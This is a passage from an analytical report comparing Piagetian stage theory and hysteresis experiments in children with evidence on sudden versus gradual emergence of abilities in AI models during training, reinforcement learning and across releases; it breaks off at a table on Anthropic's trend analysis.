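Van der Maas and Molenaar looked for a jump by giving 101 children a computerised conservation test in their classrooms 11 times in seven months. Thirty-one children used both the wrong and the right strategy during that time, and 24 of them improved sharply between two sessions, within about three weeks. One child switched during a 30-second pause in the middle of a session. Van der Maas and Molenaar acknowledge that the other children could have improved quickly but continuously between sessions.

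Their first attempt to find hysteresis was less successful. An experimenter rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10, then 20, 40 and 80 centimetres long, shortened it in the same steps, and asked at each length whether the weight had changed. One child thought the ball was heavier until the sausage reached 40 centimetres, then thought the sausage was heavier, and did not change back until it had shrunk to 10. But 43 of the 65 children were right every time, and there were only 11 cases of hysteresis or a single jump.

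### The hysteresis experiment

Jansen and van der Maas (2001) ran the best-known test of the model, reported in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*. They gave a paper version of the balance scale to 314 children aged 6 to 10 to find out whether children switch suddenly from Siegler's Rule I, which ignores distance, to Rule II, which uses distance when both sides have the same number of weights.

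In the main part of the test, both sides always had the same number of weights. Over nine problems, the difference in distance rose from one peg to five and then fell back to one. A child with hysteresis might answer "balance" until the difference reached four pegs, then switch to the correct side and keep answering correctly until the difference fell to one. A child who is simply better at noticing large differences would switch at the same point in both directions.

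Seven children showed hysteresis. Another 26 switched to the correct answer and never switched back, and 11 switched at the same point both ways. In a control series where only the shade of the weights changed, no child showed hysteresis, but nine made a single switch. Scores on a separate set of problems had two peaks. The score expected under Rule I was obtained by 52% of children and the score expected under Rule II by 24%, while only 13% fell in between. Divergence did not appear, but the other four signs did, and they appeared again in a second experiment with 302 children. Jansen and van der Maas concluded that this strongly supported a discontinuous transition.

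Seven children are too few to support such a conclusion well, especially as about 50 others gave answers that fitted none of the expected patterns. Three of the seven had switching points only one peg apart. Van der Maas and Molenaar regarded two signs as certainly unique to catastrophe models. One appeared in 2% of the children, and the other did not appear.

Schapiro and McClelland raised a more basic objection with their gradually changing neural network. An earlier version of the network had produced two humps but no hysteresis or jumps. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar had applied the tests from catastrophe theory to that version in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, and critics cited the missing signs as an argument against it. Schapiro and McClelland added random noise and let the network's attention to weight and distance shift slightly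 during a test in response to its own answers. They then trained 30 copies and gave each one the children's test at 56 points in its training.

| Pattern in the rising and falling series | Children (314) | Network (1,680 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored distance throughout | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Used distance throughout | 32.5% | 51.0% |
| Switched once and did not switch back | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 2.0% |
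| Switched at the same point both ways | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| No clear pattern | 15.9% | 6.8% |
| Missing answers | 5.7% | None |

The network showed hysteresis about as often as the children did, though it produced fewer large jumps. Schapiro and McClelland accept that a few children may have changed abruptly. But among the children who started with the score for ignoring distance and then improved, 57% ended up with an intermediate score, which a child who had switched from one rule to another should not get.

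A defender of the catastrophe model could reply that the model also includes gradual causes, so a network made of gradual parts might still have two stable states. The bigger problem is that the experiment changed the problems over a few minutes, while development changes the child over years. A child who has just noticed distance on an easy problem may keep noticing it on the harder ones that follow, and this would produce hysteresis whether she learned about distance overnight or over two years. The earlier network, which carried nothing over from one problem to the next, showed no hysteresis in 560 tests.

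A model with an all-or-nothing step can produce the same patterns. In *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (2003), van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas simulated children who either retrieve the idea of distance or don't. Each retrieval makes the next one easier. Depending on how much easier, the simulated child switches at the same point in both directions, switches at different points (hysteresis), or switches permanently. Schapiro and McClelland note that nobody had checked whether the model produces these patterns as often as children do.

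Schapiro and McClelland also reanalysed the latent classes that Jansen and van der Maas had found in the same experiment. The share of children using the more advanced rule had appeared to fall from 39% to 32% between the first and last sets of problems, even though scores had risen. This apparent decline arose because Jansen and van der Maas had fitted separate classes to each set. When Schapiro and McClelland used the first set's classes for both, the share rose from 39% to 50%, and when they used the last set's classes for both, it rose from 24% to 32%.

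### What stretching a scale can change

All these tests depend on what the numbers on a scale mean. On an interval scale, equal gaps represent equal differences, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, the numbers show only the order and not the size of the gaps. We can therefore stretch or squeeze an ordinal scale in any way that preserves the order.

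At best, most test scores can safely be treated as ordinal, meaning that they rank performances without measuring the distances between them. Suppose that a model scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in six successive months. If we decide that each point above 3 represents three times as much ability as a point below it, the same results become 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Progress now seems to triple in speed after the third month, though the model's answers are the same. A second analyst could likewise rescale the scores to remove a sudden acceleration that the first had reported. The two humps in the earlier example also came from rescaling, because the logistic function converted a bell curve of ability into scores that were mostly near the ends of the scale.

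Item response theory only partly avoids this problem. Its scale has equal intervals only if the curve it assumes between ability and success is right, and we could stretch the scale, adjust the curve to match, and fit the answers just as well. Some critics therefore call the scale of a latent trait arbitrary, as *Assessing Agreement between Multiple Raters with Missing Rating Information* mentions. The same caution applies to models that combine many AI benchmarks into one scale of ability.

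Stretching a measurement scale cannot reverse the order of scores, so evidence based on order is more robust. If children who understand more about the balance scale do worse on certain problems, they will still do worse after the scores are stretched. The same is true if one group finds task A harder than task B and another group finds B harder than A. It is also true of hysteresis. If a child switches at four pegs on the way up and two on the way down, the two switching points differ however we space the pegs. But stretching can remove an apparent sudden speed-up in progress, so that evidence is weaker unless there is a good reason to use the original units.

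### Running the tests on AI

Researchers can compare latent classes with latent traits by treating AI models as the test-takers and tasks as the items. They would need each AI model's result on each task, not just an overall score. They would fit a latent class model and a latent trait model to the results on most of the tasks, then see which better predicts the results on the rest. They would use the same data in a saltus analysis to test whether a whole type of task, such as attacks with many steps, becomes easier at once for AI models past some boundary. They would have to sort the tasks into types before looking at the results, so that the results couldn't influence the sorting.

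The main difficulty is finding enough independent models. The studies in Haslam and colleagues' collection had a median sample of about 965, far more than the number of models released by the handful of leading companies. Many more models are openly available, but a large share of them are modified copies of one another, so they can't be treated as independent members of a population. Combining hundreds of small open models with a few of the most capable ones also repeats the mistake of merging patients with people from outside the clinic, because the sample will show a gap in the middle where no models were sampled.

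Training runs are a better source of data. Researchers can train the same design many times from different random starting points and test the checkpoints at short intervals, as Schapiro and McClelland did. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run are very similar, so 56 of them do not count as 56 independent cases. Schapiro and McClelland's statistical tests therefore treated each network as one case. To look for two humps or an empty middle, evaluators should give each checkpoint every task many times and record a success rate. They should also vary the difficulty of the tasks, because equally hard tasks can create the humps by themselves.

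It is easy to design a poor test of hysteresis. For example, evaluators could give a language model hints that get stronger and then weaker. If each question comes in a new conversation and the model has no memory of the earlier ones, the order of the hints cannot affect its answers, so hysteresis is impossible. If all the questions come in one conversation, the model may stick to its previous answers, but this reveals little about how it acquired the ability.

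A more relevant experiment would vary the training. Researchers could gradually raise the share of computer code in the training data until an ability appears, then lower it to see whether the ability disappears at the same point. They would have to hold each mixture constant until performance settled, because any network takes time to learn and forget, and so lags behind a changing mixture even if it has only one stable state. To test for slow recovery, they could make small random changes to the weights of successive checkpoints, resume training, and time how long each takes to return to its earlier performance. Recovery should take longer as a jump approaches.

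Researchers have already run some of these tests on small networks. Raijmakers and colleagues applied the catastrophe tests, Jansen and van der Maas tried latent classes, and Schapiro and McClelland ran the hysteresis series on checkpoints. But their networks learned a single task, and Schapiro and McClelland's had only four units between its inputs and outputs. These studies all predate large language models, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated the tests at that scale. Latent trait models are used on current AI systems to produce the stitched benchmark scales, but those scales assume a continuum and so cannot be evidence for one.

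Outsiders can compare classes and traits if developers or evaluators publish results task by task. Experiments on hysteresis and recovery require access to checkpoints and the ability to continue training, so for the most capable models, the developer has to run the experiments or let someone else do so.

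## Experiments on how abilities appear during training and scaling

The debate about jumps in AI abilities began with comparisons of fully trained models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, while the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) did far better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, but models with 70 to 280 billion did. GPT-3's developers had suggested that its design might explain why it failed a test about the meanings of words, but Google's PaLM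 later passed with much the same design and 540 billion parameters. If abilities can appear this unpredictably, dangerous ones presumably could too.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and the model gets credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p then scores about p⁵. This score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, even if p rises smoothly.

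Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether scoring rules can make abilities seem to appear suddenly. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed steady improvement with model size. When they set many more problems, even the smallest models scored above chance under the original rule. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules: one gives a point only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model rates the right option as the most likely. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough rule.

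Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported the lead author's view that this could perhaps lay the safety worry to rest. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought it did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism, having found that on six of their tasks small models' predictions were already improving while their scores stayed flat. But they thought harsh scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on many tests where the model only had to choose an option.

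### A task with fifty steps

All-or-nothing scoring has a larger effect on longer tasks. Suppose a task has 50 independent steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes the task only 0.5% of the time, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. At 95% per step it finishes 8% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 61% of the time. The per-step gain from 95% to 99% is slightly smaller than the gain from 90% to 95%, but it raises the task success rate by 53 percentage points instead of 7.

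So the skill can improve smoothly while success on the whole task jumps. For someone worried about cyberattacks, the all-or-nothing score may still be the right one, because an attack that completes 49 of its 50 steps may do no harm. The jump from 8% to 61% therefore matters for policy, even though the skill itself improved gradually. The jump is also a reason to test the steps separately. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, an evaluator who runs the whole task 100 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it succeed, whereas testing single steps would show how close it is to succeeding.

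The steps in real tasks are not independent, so multiplying their individual success rates can underestimate or overestimate success on the whole task. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on chains of software tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the tasks done one at a time, which would imply a 35% success rate on chains of 20 if the steps were independent. It completed 72.7% of those chains, partly because the benchmark checks fewer intermediate results in chains. In *h1* (2025), a model solved 83% of school mathematics problems, which would imply 57% on chains of three, but it solved only 20%. Linking problems together apparently takes some skill that single problems do not test. Evaluators can therefore treat reliability on single steps as a warning sign, but they can't use it to calculate success on the whole task.

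*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to the length of task that a model can complete. A model has an even chance of completing about 13 steps if it is 95% reliable on each step, 69 steps at 99% and 690 at 99.9%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a steady percentage fall in the error rate can therefore be enough to make the manageable length grow exponentially.

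### Jumps that survive finer scoring

If scoring rules caused every jump, the jumps would disappear whenever researchers used a finer rule. Some do not.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their training loss instead of their size. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text, so it reflects both the model's size and how much it was trained. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to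 climb.

The four tests were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On the two exams, the flat stretch remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability a model assigned to the right option, which can rise gradually. They also used the Brier score, a measure of error in probabilities that had made the jumps disappear in the 2023 study. It improved before the threshold, but was still no better than the score a model would get by rating all four options equally likely.

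This looks more like a bend in the curve than a jump, because scores rose gradually once the loss was low enough. All four tests showed the same threshold, but they are two kinds of test, each in two languages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated tests would be.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that chance can decide whether a model has an ability. They trained the same design many times with different random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. This split is weak evidence by itself, but it remained when the researchers replaced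 right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure of error.

As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trains one model at each size, as is usual, will see a jump at whichever size a run first happens to succeed. The one abrupt change across sizes came at three layers, where successful runs first appeared. This may be a real minimum size for the ability, but it is well below the size at which most models acquire it.

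Training large models repeatedly is too expensive, so for MMLU, Zhao and colleagues started from an existing model with 500 million parameters, then reset part of it and retrained it 80 times. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, the copies' scores split into two groups, and above 20%, all copies scored around 25%, the level of guessing, or better. The copies near zero did worse than guessing because they failed to give valid answers, so the jump mostly reflects learning to take the test rather than learning the subjects.

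Their grammar experiment comes closer to showing a difference in kind. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two different rules. The English rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary. Given "The unicorn that can sing does dance", the English rule produces "Does the unicorn that can sing dance?" and the simpler one produces "Can the unicorn that sing does dance?". On sentences where the rules give different results, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, so each was following one rule consistently. Three-layer models scored around 70% and followed neither. The six-layer models had given the same answers for different reasons, as the children had with the balanced beam before they added weights, and the difference showed only on the new sentences.

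### What changes inside the network

Psychologists have to infer a child's method from what she says and does, but researchers can inspect a network directly. Most current language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. If "Potter" has followed "Harry" once in a text, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" after the next "Harry".

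*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) links the formation of induction heads to a short window in training when models become much better at using earlier text. The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also appeared when the researchers trained small models on different data. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examined a small transformer that had to copy the correct label from examples in its prompt. The model first learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt. Then induction heads formed, and its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%. First-layer heads contributed directly to its answers early in training but hardly did so by the end, which suggests that its method changed as well as its accuracy. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) accounted for the whole transition in an even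 simpler network with only three adjustable quantities.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested causation directly, rather than relying on correlation, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a public family of language models, with ten training runs from different random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. The jump came at a different time in each run and earlier, on average, in larger models, while in some small models it never happened.

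Baherwani and colleagues then copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the leap into the one just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, which is strong evidence that the new patterns produced the ability. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the leap took less than 1% of training, but it could have been gradual within that interval.

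A score can also jump long after the internal change has begun. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on simple rule-based tasks such as clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2. Some networks memorised their training examples, failed on new ones for a long time, and then rose from chance to perfect scores on them. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) analysed such a network and found that the circuit for the general solution grew gradually while the test score was still flat. The score jumped later, as the network lost its memorised answers. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a similar build-up before sudden success in networks that went through their training data only once, so the pattern does not depend on memorisation.

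*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, infers that testing the behaviour of intermediate checkpoints offers limited assurance about the final model. If the mechanism behind an ability grows gradually, however, developers who know what to look for could detect it before the ability appears.

This hope depends on which account of grokking is right. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that a network stays in a low-accuracy state until random noise in training pushes it over a barrier into a better one. On the hilly track, the ball is already beside a deeper valley and needs a push to reach it. This would be hysteresis, the sign that van der Maas and Molenaar looked for in children, and there might be no gradual build-up to detect beforehand.

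Other researchers have divided whole training runs into stages. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) does this with a geometric measure of roughly how freely the weights can change without worsening the predictions. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists the five stages that this method found in a small language model. The model learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns, then began to form heads that attend to the previous token, and then induction heads. The researchers did not determine what mainly changed in the fifth stage.

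The geometric measure does not depend on test scores, and Piaget had no such independent measure for his stages. But Brainerd would probably say that the fifth stage is described and not explained. The underlying theory is also incomplete. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have verified it for an idealised kind of learning in small models, and its link to ordinary training is still a conjecture.

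### Jumps during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the scoring rule affects how researchers see the model and, because it is also the reward, determines what the model learns. If the reward is all-or-nothing and every attempt fails, the model gets no information about which attempts were closer to succeeding.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, gave a model with 4 billion parameters puzzles about a toy factory that sorts robots by their coloured tape. The model had to write its solutions in a programming language the researchers had invented, which it could not have seen before. On one family of puzzles it never succeeded, even with 128 tries at each. Training with an all-or-nothing reward did not help. The researchers then rewarded the model for each test case its program passed, before switching back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more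 steps it still succeeded less than 1% of the time, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%. The same method failed on a harder family of puzzles.

In another experiment, the model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls, and its success rate jumped to about 70% near step 200. It could then combine skills it had practised separately, succeeding 60–70% of the time on some new combinations. Its success rate was below 10% on hard versions of the practised problems and near zero on problems that needed a different approach.

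Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied whether related skills arrive together. In their text game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, a player should switch. The game has nine such rules, one for each kind of obstacle. The researchers first trained small transformers on games in which players seldom switched in time, then applied reinforcement learning. They counted a rule as learned if the probability of switching rose by more than five percentage points. Of 210 runs, 138 learned none of the rules, 53 learned all nine, and only 19 learned some of them. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 points.

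This is the clearest case of concurrence in any of these experiments, but the nine obstacles pose essentially the same problem. They are more like a single Piagetian task repeated with nine differently shaped glasses of water than like Piaget's separate tasks with amount, weight and volume.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also predicted the odds that a run would take off. Their training method compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so the model can learn to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switches and wins. They calculated how many such groups to expect from the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. When they expected about 10, 10% of runs took off, compared with 50% at 35 and 90% at 80. When they gave more training to models that had rarely switched, they expected 15.1 of 20 runs to take off, and 15 did. As in the experiments with different seeds,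 the odds change gradually, although each run either jumps or doesn't.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) mathematically derives a similar plateau and jump for training that mixes short and long tasks with large gaps in difficulty between them.

Progress in large training runs can nevertheless look smooth. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that the average pass rate on 1,000 problems follows an S-shaped curve as computing power grows. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that an S-curve and a simpler logarithmic curve both fit such results closely. Both curves reliably forecast results in mathematics up to twice the computing power, but the forecasts for coding and planning varied more. These findings are compatible with sudden jumps, because an average over many problems can rise smoothly while the model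 masters individual problems suddenly at different times. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend separately tracking the problems a model cannot yet solve at all.

### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network's knowledge consists of many discrete skills, called quanta, and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first. If the skills' frequencies of use follow a power law, many separate jumps in ability average out to the smooth decline in loss that researchers observe.

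Suppose each prediction needs exactly one skill. The most common skill is needed in 1/2 of cases, the next in 1/6, the next in 1/12, and the kth in 1/(k(k + 1)). These fractions add up to 1. If a model fails whenever it lacks the skill, its error rate after learning the first n skills is 1/(n + 1), which is 10% after 9 skills, 1% after 99, and 0.1% after 999. Learning the hundredth skill lowers the overall error rate from 1% to 0.99%, a change too small to notice on a chart, but it raises the score on a test that uses only that skill from 0 to 100%.

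Under this theory, smooth overall progress is not evidence that individual abilities will arrive smoothly. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the theory's predictions on toy data, and tentatively found that real language models use skills at roughly the frequencies it requires. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later work in which researchers split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average loss.

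*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers can identify the theory's quanta only after the fact, that many do not correspond to any recognisable skill, and that the theory typically treats them as independent when some skills build on others. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory usually predicts that loss will fall more slowly over training than it does. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel instead of one at a time. Both patterns are possible in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), which calls training "stage-like" if a network finishes learning one skill before it starts on the next. This requires the starting times to be further apart than the time each skill takes to learn.

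### Networks that develop like children

James McClelland had earlier shown how a gradual learning rule could produce stage-like behaviour, using a balance-scale network that he and Schapiro later developed further. One set of connections carried information about the weights and another about their distances from the fulcrum. After each problem, the learning rule adjusted every connection slightly to reduce the error. Because most of the training problems had the weights at equal distances, the network first came to rely on weight alone. It ignored distance for a long time and then began to use it fairly quickly, as children do when they move from Siegler's Rule I to Rule II.

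Learning speeds up because information has to pass through two connections in a row. While both are weak, strengthening either one barely affects the output, so the learning rule barely changes them. Once both have grown a little, changing either one affects the output more, and learning accelerates.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), worked out exact learning curves for simplified networks of this kind. Let s be the strength of a distinction in the training data, such as the difference between plants and animals, and let a be how much of it the network has learned so far. With time in suitable units, a changes at the rate

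da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Learning is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because s − a is small. If a starts at a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

Suppose the broad distinction between plants and animals has strength 3 and the finer one between birds and fish has strength 1. The table shows how much of each the network has learned, starting from 0.001 for both.

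| Time | Plants and animals (s = 3) | Birds and fish (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 1% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

At time 2, an observer would see a network that has learned the broad distinction but almost nothing of the finer one. Yet the same rule applies throughout, and nothing special happens between the two periods of fast learning. In a network with only one layer of connections, the rate would be proportional to s − a, so learning would be fastest at the start, with no plateau. The order in which the network learns the distinctions depends on their strengths, which researchers can calculate from the data before training begins. The exact formula holds only for simplified, linear networks.

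Bayesian neural networks can also reproduce the order of children's development. In *Emulating Human Developmental Stages with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), they learned when a moving object should stay visible as it passes a screen, and went through the same sequence of partly correct rules as infants.

### Which of the five properties appear

Abruptness has the most support of the five properties of a stage, at least for narrow skills. Performance rises fast after a long plateau in pattern copying, grokking and some reinforcement learning runs, and in several of these cases the rise is still fast under finer scoring. How fast a rise must be to count as abrupt is still a matter of definition, since the curves of Saxe and his colleagues are smooth.

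There is good evidence of a difference in kind in a few cases, such as the models that followed different grammar rules and the transformer that came to rely on induction heads. For most abilities, including those measured by MMLU, we cannot tell from a sudden rise in scores whether the model's method changed.

Researchers have done much better than Piaget at finding causes they can measure independently. They can transplant attention patterns, count the expected successes before reinforcement learning, or calculate the strength of a distinction from the data. But each of these predicts or produces a particular ability, and none is a cause that would improve many unrelated abilities at once.

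Most of the evidence for a fixed order is the kind that Brainerd dismissed. According to research cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* notes that they also learn short word patterns before longer ones. In *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), small transformers learned an artificial grammar in clear stages, starting with short patterns and moving to progressively larger parts of the sentence structure. In all these cases, the later task more or less contains the earlier one. When Baherwani and colleagues trained networks from different random seeds on a task whose parts did not depend on one another, the networks learned the parts in different orders.

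Concurrence has the least support. Close variants of one skill can arrive together, as in the game with the chests, but the ability to simulate bouncing balls did not extend even to all problems about bouncing balls. If the quantisation model is roughly right, a large model goes through very many jumps scattered throughout training, with no shared period of change. Individual abilities would then have real boundaries, but the model as a whole would not develop in stages. Most of these experiments used small networks or simple tasks, though, so they can't rule out broader reorganisations in the largest models.

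## Trends across released AI models

Companies apply their thresholds to whole models, so the improvement from one model to the next matters more to them than the many small jumps within a training run. If AI advanced in stages, successive releases should show periods when many abilities improved quickly together, separated by periods of slower progress. Brainerd was willing to accept that pattern in children as a sign of a common cause.

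No single benchmark can measure the differences between models across the whole record. Early language models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though some were much better than others. Nearly all recent models would get top marks on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning about what a pronoun refers to.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by "stitching" benchmarks together. They assume that an AI model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

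score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the AI model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and it is high when the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard. As in the Rasch model, σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which converts its input into a score between 0 and 100%. The formula adds a slope to the Rasch model and applies to average benchmark scores instead of answers to single questions.

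Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. This lets them compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The data do not determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units, so the researchers set the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023, is at 1.60, and GPT-5, from 2025, is at 2.65.

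Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4. GPT-4's predicted score is σ(4 × −0.4), or 17%, and GPT-5's is σ(4 × 0.65), or 93%. If the slope were 1, the same two models would score 40% and 66%.

The capability of the best available models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that pace, models take two years to go from 10% to 90% on the example benchmark, and one year on a benchmark twice as steep. Scores on a single benchmark can therefore rise sharply while capability grows at a constant rate.

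### A bend in 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the capabilities of the leading models over time, joined at the date that gave the best fit, April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 after it. The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about three years at the earlier rate and about a year and a half at the later one. The second slope is 1.95 times the first, just under the factor of 2 that the researchers had chosen as their criterion for an acceleration.

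The method is also prone to false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which progress never sped up, it reported an acceleration in 38% of them on average. When progress did accelerate, it usually detected a doubling within two or three months if the data were not too noisy. But if one period in five contained a real doubling and the method never missed one, only about 40% of its alarms would be genuine. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

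Two lines fitted to a smooth upward curve would also have different slopes, because some breakpoint always fits best, even if the curve has no sudden change in slope. It would be useful to compare curves here, as Ganger and Brent did for toddlers' vocabularies.

The cause of the bend is also uncertain. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues think these models probably explain why progress then outpaced the earlier trend. However, the fitted bend comes several months before the first of these models. Either the fitted date is slightly off, which could easily happen with so few record-setting models, or something else had already sped up progress.

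Even a well-established bend in the trend would show a change in pace, not a new stage. The formula gives each AI model a single number on a continuous scale, so if a model began to solve problems in an entirely new way, the formula would only give it a higher number. Stretching the scale's units would also change the size of the bend, as it would on any latent trait scale.

### Do the abilities rise together?

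The stitched scale is more useful for testing concurrence, because we can check how well a single number predicts an AI model's scores across benchmarks. Ho and colleagues measured this with R², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40, so a model that does well on one benchmark will usually do well on the others.

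As with Fischer's shoe sizes, though, the scores may correlate only because they all increase with release date and computing power. An R² of 0.8 may mostly reflect GPT-5 being better than GPT-4 at nearly everything. A stricter test would compare models of similar release date and size to see whether those ahead in mathematics are also ahead in, say, reading images.

Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the two companies concentrate on different skills. Such differences matter most among models of similar capability. The ten most capable models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, a gap of at most 20 percentage points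 on a benchmark with a slope of 4, so a company's choice of emphasis can easily reverse their order.

Another approach is principal components analysis, a relative of factor analysis. It finds the combination of scores that explains the most variation between models, then the combination that explains the most of what is left, and so on. In 2025, Greg Burnham of the research organisation Epoch AI applied it to nearly the same data and found that two components explained most of the variation. The first was close to the general capability that Ho and colleagues estimate. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

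AI models have something like a general ability, plus a profile of strengths and weaknesses that varies by developer. Their abilities are more unified than Piaget's critics found children's to be, but that unity does not amount to a stage. Scores that all rise with time would produce one large component anyway.

Evidence of a stage would be a whole group of benchmarks becoming easier than the formula predicts, at about the same point for every company's models. The saltus model looks for this pattern in children. The mismatches that Ho and colleagues describe distinguish one company's models from another's, not earlier models from later ones. The study also used average scores because results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks, so its data can't be used to compare latent classes with latent traits.

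The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so they offer little guidance on whether skill in biology rises along with skill in cybersecurity. A company would want to know this before relying on a single overall capability level.

### A model above the line

In April 2026 Anthropic looked for a bend among its own models, after Claude Mythos Preview had scored unusually well. It used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the stitching method to updated data and reports the results in larger units. Anthropic included internal benchmarks, so its figures are not comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. The ratio between the slopes depended heavily on where Anthropic placed the bend:

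| Model at the bend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
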